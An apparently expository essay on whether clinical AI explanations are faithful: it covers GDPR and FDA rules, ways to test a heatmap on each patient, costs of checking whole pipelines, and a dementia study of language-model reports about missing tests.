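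The ruling leaves room for disagreement about how individual the explanation must be. An organisation could cite the passages that require it to disclose only the criteria and personal data it used, and then give every patient nearly the same list. But the Court also refers to the result in the individual case, and its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a right to know how the decision about that particular person was made. A list of what the model usually relies on would not tell patient B how the model reached its result in their case.

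The Austrian court had also asked whether the person must be able to check that the decision was really based on the information she is given. An expert in the case had proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. She could then have tried to reproduce her score and compared it with the others. The Court of Justice did not adopt this proposal or suggest another way to check. An organisation that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court could in principle compare the explanation with the model, but the ruling doesn't require it to.

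### Does the GDPR right apply to a diagnosis?

If a doctor considers the score along with her own examination, the decision is not based *solely* on automated processing, and the right may not apply. But the Court of Justice has read this condition broadly, holding in *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about another credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score counts as a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

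A patient could argue that the same principle covers a hospital that nearly always follows a vendor's score. The hospital could reply that a diagnosis isn't a contract and that its doctors are free to disagree with the score. Clinicians in one of the studies described earlier usually agreed with the AI. But a doctor may agree with a model that often because she reached the same diagnosis herself, so a court would need to know how she made her decision.

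Patients have a separate right under Article 15 to see the data held about them and check that it is correct. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court confirmed that this right covers data that an organisation generates about a person, such as a credit profile, so it should also cover a model score. A patient could find a mistyped creatinine value this way, but she wouldn't learn whether it had affected her score.

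### American law on reviewing a recommendation

In the United States, a company that makes diagnostic software first has to establish whether it is a medical device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It is not intended to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
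2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

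All software that analyses scans fails the first condition, so a chest X-ray classifier is a device however well it explains its scores. So is software that analyses continuous glucose readings or photographs of skin. Software that works from a radiologist's written report can avoid device regulation if it meets the other conditions.

For models that use patient records, the fourth condition comes closest to requiring explanations. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends information about the individual patient, including any missing data, and says it helps if the professional can see how the software applied its logic to that patient.

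In one example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm that learned from 100,000 cases at ten sites. The software comes with a summary of its performance, but the FDA would still treat it as a device, partly because the professional cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendations. An accurate description of the whole system is therefore not enough to meet the condition.

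To satisfy the FDA's concern, the listed variables would have to be the ones that influenced the recommendation. The FDA doesn't say how a company should show this. It says some companies may need usability testing, which can show whether professionals understand the information but not whether it accurately describes the model.

Another FDA example suggests that a professional can review a recommendation without knowing how the model produced it. The software lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline. If the software simply applies the guideline, the match faithfully explains the recommendation. But a machine-learning model could recommend a treatment based on other factors, and the software could then display a guideline that supports it. The doctor could confirm that the treatment is appropriate without finding out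 what led the model to recommend it.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA used to discuss urgency under the third condition and that moving it has not changed the overall approach. The FDA still hasn't defined when a decision counts as urgent.

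Software that fails any of the conditions is a device, which the FDA can regulate. Failing a condition doesn't make the software illegal, and section 520(o) doesn't require devices to explain their outputs. So the developer of a chest X-ray model has no duty under this section to give reasons for a patient's score.

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator jointly issued voluntary principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic "when available". Logic includes how the device reached an output, so the principles apply to individual scores. But they define explainability by whether a person can understand the logic, so a developer could meet that definition with a clear explanation that misdescribes the model.

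## What must a clinical pipeline do before it shows an explanation?

A clinical pipeline consists of the software that prepares a patient's data, the diagnostic model and the explanation method. Before it shows a doctor the reason for a patient's score, it should test that reason on that patient's data. The two best-developed sets of guidelines for clinical explanations don't include this test, though they cover some of the preparation for it.

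### Existing guidelines

The guidelines that Jin and colleagues published in 2022 set five criteria for an explanation. Doctors should be able to understand it without technical knowledge, and it should suit the way they make decisions. It should be truthful, the guidelines' word for faithful. It should also look reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong, but truthfulness takes priority over this criterion. Finally, it should be fast enough for the clinic.

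Jin and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on grading brain tumours from MRI scans, and 12 of them on detecting torn cartilage in knee MRI scans. In a deletion test, several methods clearly beat random removal on brain tumours, but none did on knees. A method's rank on one task did not predict its rank on the other, so a hospital has to test methods on its own task rather than pick one from a published ranking.

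No method met the truthfulness criterion on both tasks, and none produced explanations that reliably looked more reasonable when the model was right. The second failure is less serious than it sounds, because a faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis can look sensible, as in the earlier heart failure example.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) criticise the 2022 guidelines for covering only images and for not measuring real clinical benefit. The 14 items in their own *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* cover the purpose of the explanations, how clinicians rate them and whether different methods agree. But the checklist is weaker on faithfulness. For images, it measures correctness by overlap with the diseased area, which tests plausibility. It also recommends that dashboards show doctors only highly relevant variables that they can act on. This advice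 would hide the printed marker that causes patient B, who has clear lungs, to score 0.90.

Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* reports that no validated instrument yet covers both faithfulness and clinical relevance. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* applied the checklist to blood glucose predictions by asking clinicians to compare the model's decision paths with standard protocols, which again tests plausibility.

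### State a claim that a test could refute

Suppose patient B's heatmap highlights a blood vessel in his right lung. "The model focused on this area" is too vague to test. The developer has to choose a more definite claim and write down which change to the film would refute it. With an alert threshold of 0.80, the possible claims include these:

| Claim about the vessel | Change to the film | The claim is false if | Score for B |
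|---|---|---|---|
| The score depended on it | Cover the vessel | The score stays the same | 0.90, so false |
| It was enough for an alert | Cover everything else | The score falls below 0.80 | 0.10, so false |
| Nothing else mattered | Cover other areas, singly and together | The score changes | 0.10 without the marker, so false |

The developer also has to decide how large a change must be to count. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting should justify such choices. A doctor who uses the heatmap to decide whether to override an alert needs to know what the score depended on, so the pipeline should at least test the claim in the top row.

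This step takes staff time but almost no computing. Its main drawback is that the hospital has to give up any explanation that nobody can turn into a testable claim.

### Explain the system that the hospital runs

An explanation of the classifier alone can be wrong about the alert, because other software in the pipeline also affects it. If that software crops the corners of each film, it removes the marker, which then cannot raise patient B's score, however strongly the classifier responds to markers. If the software sets the contrast from the brightest point on the film, covering a white marker also changes how the lungs look. The tester should therefore cover the marker on the original film and run the whole system again.

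Some systems average the scores of several models, and a heatmap from one model may not describe the average. Calibration also changes scores, adjusting them to match how often patients really have the disease. If it lowers a score from 0.90 to 0.60, attributions that added up to 0.90 no longer add up to the displayed score.

Why a patient was flagged also depends partly on where the hospital set the threshold, which a heatmap cannot show. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared racial groups within one hospital, using 117 chest X-ray models. The AUC did not differ significantly between the groups in any model, but the false alarm rate at the shared threshold did.

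Testing the whole system costs more than testing one model. If the system averages five models, every test takes five times as many runs.

### Test the explanations before release

If an explanation method is right for every patient except the 3% who are like B, its average accuracy is 97% even though it is always wrong for B's group. The average alone won't reveal this failure, but a developer who also reports results for each X-ray machine is much more likely to notice it.

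The faithfulness of real methods also varies between groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how well LIME's simple models agreed with the models they explained, and found that the largest gap in agreement between a subgroup and the average ranged from 0.1% to 21.4%. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) compares heatmaps across four grades of breast density, because dense tissue can hide a lesion and worse heatmaps would disadvantage those patients further. It measures overlap with the lesion, which it describes as a weak proxy for quality, so a hospital would also need to test in each group whether the highlighted area affects the model's score.

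Recorded characteristics such as age or machine may not identify the worst-affected patients. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found larger gaps between subgroups discovered in the data than between recorded ones. In one discovered subgroup, the model detected 98.4% of enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 1.7% of patients without an enlarged heart. These are gaps in accuracy, but a tester could check explanations in the same subgroups.

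The main difficulty is finding enough patients. If the explanations pass for all 30 patients in a group, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 patients without a failure. Only 3% of films resemble B's, so the hospital would need about 10,000 films to find 300 like his. For a presentation with only four recorded cases, the failure rate could be as high as about 53% even if all four passed.

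### Check each patient's explanation

When patient B's film arrives, the pipeline covers the blood vessel and runs the system once more. The score stays at 0.90, which shows that the explanation is false.

A fall in the score would have been harder to interpret. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* warns that a change in output does not by itself show that an explanation was faithful. The patch itself, rather than the loss of the vessel beneath it, might have lowered the score. The pipeline should therefore also cover areas of the same size elsewhere and repeat the test with a different fill.

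A similar check works for written explanations. *WeNLEX* (2026) describes a test in which a separate model, CheXagent, finds the part of a chest X-ray that the explanation refers to. The tester then covers that part and runs the diagnostic model again. If CheXagent picks the wrong part, the test can reject a faithful explanation or accept an unfaithful one.

Covering the vessel shows that the explanation is wrong but doesn't reveal the marker. To find the marker, the pipeline could cover every patch of the film in turn, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did with a grid of 16 × 16 patches. When it covers the patch containing the marker, B's score falls to 0.10. But this search could miss the marker in several ways:

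- The marker lies across two patches, and the model can still recognise it from either half.
- The film has two markers, and either one is enough to raise the score.
- The portable machine also changes the contrast of the whole film, and the model responds to that, so no single patch matters.

These are rough costs for one film if each run of a model takes 0.02 seconds:

| Check | Runs per model | One model | Average of five models |
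|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted area and five others, two fills each | 12 | 0.24 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Every patch in a 16 × 16 grid | 256 | 5 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Every patch, two fills | 512 | 10 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Every pair of patches | 32,640 | 11 minutes | 54 minutes |

Explanations take much longer to compute for larger scans and slower models. On three-dimensional brain scans, Jin and colleagues needed 0.7 seconds for a Grad-CAM heatmap, about 7 minutes for LIME and 29 minutes for occlusion. Testing a language model can be slower still. Suppose a hospital removes ten findings from a case one at a time and asks the model for 50 answers to each version, including the original. At five seconds per answer, the 550 answers would take about 46 minutes.

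A hospital could save time by running the 12-run check on every film and searching the whole grid only when that check fails. *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes a similar system that gives most cases a quick explanation, identifies those whose explanation is probably poor, and uses more computation on them.

### Plan for failed checks

The hospital has to decide before release what a doctor sees when an explanation fails. If the heatmap just disappears, the doctor may not realise that anything went wrong. The screen could show the score with a warning in place of the heatmap, or withhold the score too.

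Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, recommend withholding both the prediction and the explanation when the estimated quality of the explanation is too low. They trained a second model to make that estimate. A hospital can set the cut-off by how many extra cases its staff can handle. If 5% of 200 films a day fall below it, doctors have to read ten films a day without the AI.

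The estimates were only moderately reliable on the two medical datasets. A good explanation received a higher estimate than a bad one 67% of the time for breast cancer surgery and 77% of the time for sleep recordings. The diagnostic model's own confidence was a poor substitute. On the sleep recordings, it tended to be higher when the explanation was bad, and was higher for the good explanation only 24% of the time.

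Stradiotti and colleagues count an explanation as good only if it is faithful, stable and plausible. Applying this standard to patient B would be a mistake. An explanation that names the marker is faithful but makes no medical sense, so the system would reject it and the doctor would never learn about the marker.

The pipeline should handle these failures differently. If the heatmap highlights the vessel and fails the check, the pipeline should hide the heatmap and show the reason. If the heatmap highlights the marker and passes, the pipeline should show the doctor that the score came from the marker. Withholding the 0.90 as well is probably safer, since clinicians in trials often followed wrong scores even when the heatmap showed an irrelevant feature. However, the hospital will then sometimes withhold a score that happened to be right.

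### Repeat the tests and keep a log

An explanation describes a particular version of a model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) studied a fraud-detection model that was retrained as transactions changed. Explanations from before the change were consistently less faithful to the retrained model than new ones. Fraud data may behave differently from medical data, but a hospital has the same reason to repeat its tests after each update. It should also repeat them when it changes the threshold, the image-processing software or the X-ray machines. Searching the full grid on 10,000 films takes 2.56 million runs, or about 14 hours at 0.02 seconds each.

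The pipeline should record each input, the software versions, the threshold, the result of the check and exactly what the doctor saw. Running the explanation method again may not reproduce the display, because methods such as LIME use random samples. *CARE-ECG* (2026) describes a system for heart tracings that keeps its intermediate results for audit and records when it uses a fallback explanation. The system's "hallucination score" compares the explanation with retrieved facts, so a good score does not show that the explanation matches the model.

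The log may also help staff find a shortcut that the check on a single film missed. One failed explanation for patient B could look like a glitch, but if most failures come from the portable machine, staff have a reason to inspect its films. This holds even if the model is responding to the contrast of the whole film.

### When several models work in sequence

Suppose one model outlines suspicious areas on a film, another calculates a pneumonia score from their size, and a language model writes the report. On patient B's film, the outlining model mistakes the marker for an opacity. SHAP correctly attributes the high score to the size of the outlined area. The language model then accurately turns the SHAP values into a sentence saying that a large opacity raised the score. Both explanations match their inputs, even though patient B has no opacity.

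Small error rates also add up across stages. If a pipeline has three stages, each stage's explanation is right for 95% of patients, and the errors are independent, then all three explanations are right for only 86% of patients.

Some methods trace attributions back through the entire sequence of models. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) does this for a neural network that supplies features to a set of decision trees. Such methods need access to the models' internals, which a hospital may not have if it buys the models from different companies. The hospital can still cover the marker on the original film and rerun the pipeline. If the opacity disappears from the report, the marker was responsible. This test doesn't identify which model made the mistake, so the log should also keep each stage's output.

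### A study of dementia predictions with missing tests

Kamalov (2026) tested such a sequence in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. A model predicted whether patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Shapley values divided the credit for each prediction among six types of data, and a language model turned these values into a short report for a doctor.

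The study used 307 patients with complete data, 91 of whom developed dementia. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly types of data: MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype. He also compared five ways of handling the gaps, such as filling them with average values. He could then put the real results back and see how the prediction changed. Four language models wrote 51,200 reports about 40 of the patients.

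On average, between 12% and 23% of the attribution went to tests the model had not been given. With all four tests missing, the share rose to between 28% and 45%. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and treats it as unfaithful, because a missing test contains no information about the patient. But the prediction may have depended on the substituted value, or on the fact that the test was missing. In that case the attribution is faithful, but it should be labeled "no PET result, average value used" instead of "PET".

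Kamalov then gave the language models increasingly strict instructions. Three were small, openly available Qwen models, and the other was Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Instructions | Missing tests acknowledged, Qwen | Correct claims about the value of a missing test, Qwen | Correct claims about the value of a missing test, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of available data only | 48% | 39% | 17% |
| Missing tests named | 88% | 27% | 6% |
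| Fixed template | 85% | 41% | 82% |
| Template, with claims checked and revised | 84% | 69% | 99.9% |

The last two columns cover claims about whether doing a missing test would change the prediction, which could influence what a doctor orders next. To check these claims, a program put the real result back and measured whether the predicted risk moved by at least 10 percentage points. It returned false claims to the language model for up to three rounds of revision. About 10% of the Qwen reports still had a failed claim after revision, so a hospital would need a plan for those reports.

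Kamalov used the same test to correct the claims and to grade them, so the 99.9% is less impressive than it looks. A hospital couldn't run this test on a patient who has never had a PET scan, since there is no result to put back. Kamalov suggests leaving such claims out or trying hypothetical values. For example, the report could give the predicted risk for a positive scan and for a negative one.

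The program also missed most errors about whether a finding had raised or lowered the risk. In a separate sample of 50 Qwen reports, 27 contained such an error or misstated a fact about the patient, according to annotations that another language model drafted and a doctor confirmed. The program flagged none of them. It recognised few of these statements as claims, so a report could pass the check and still state that a finding had raised the risk when it had lowered it.
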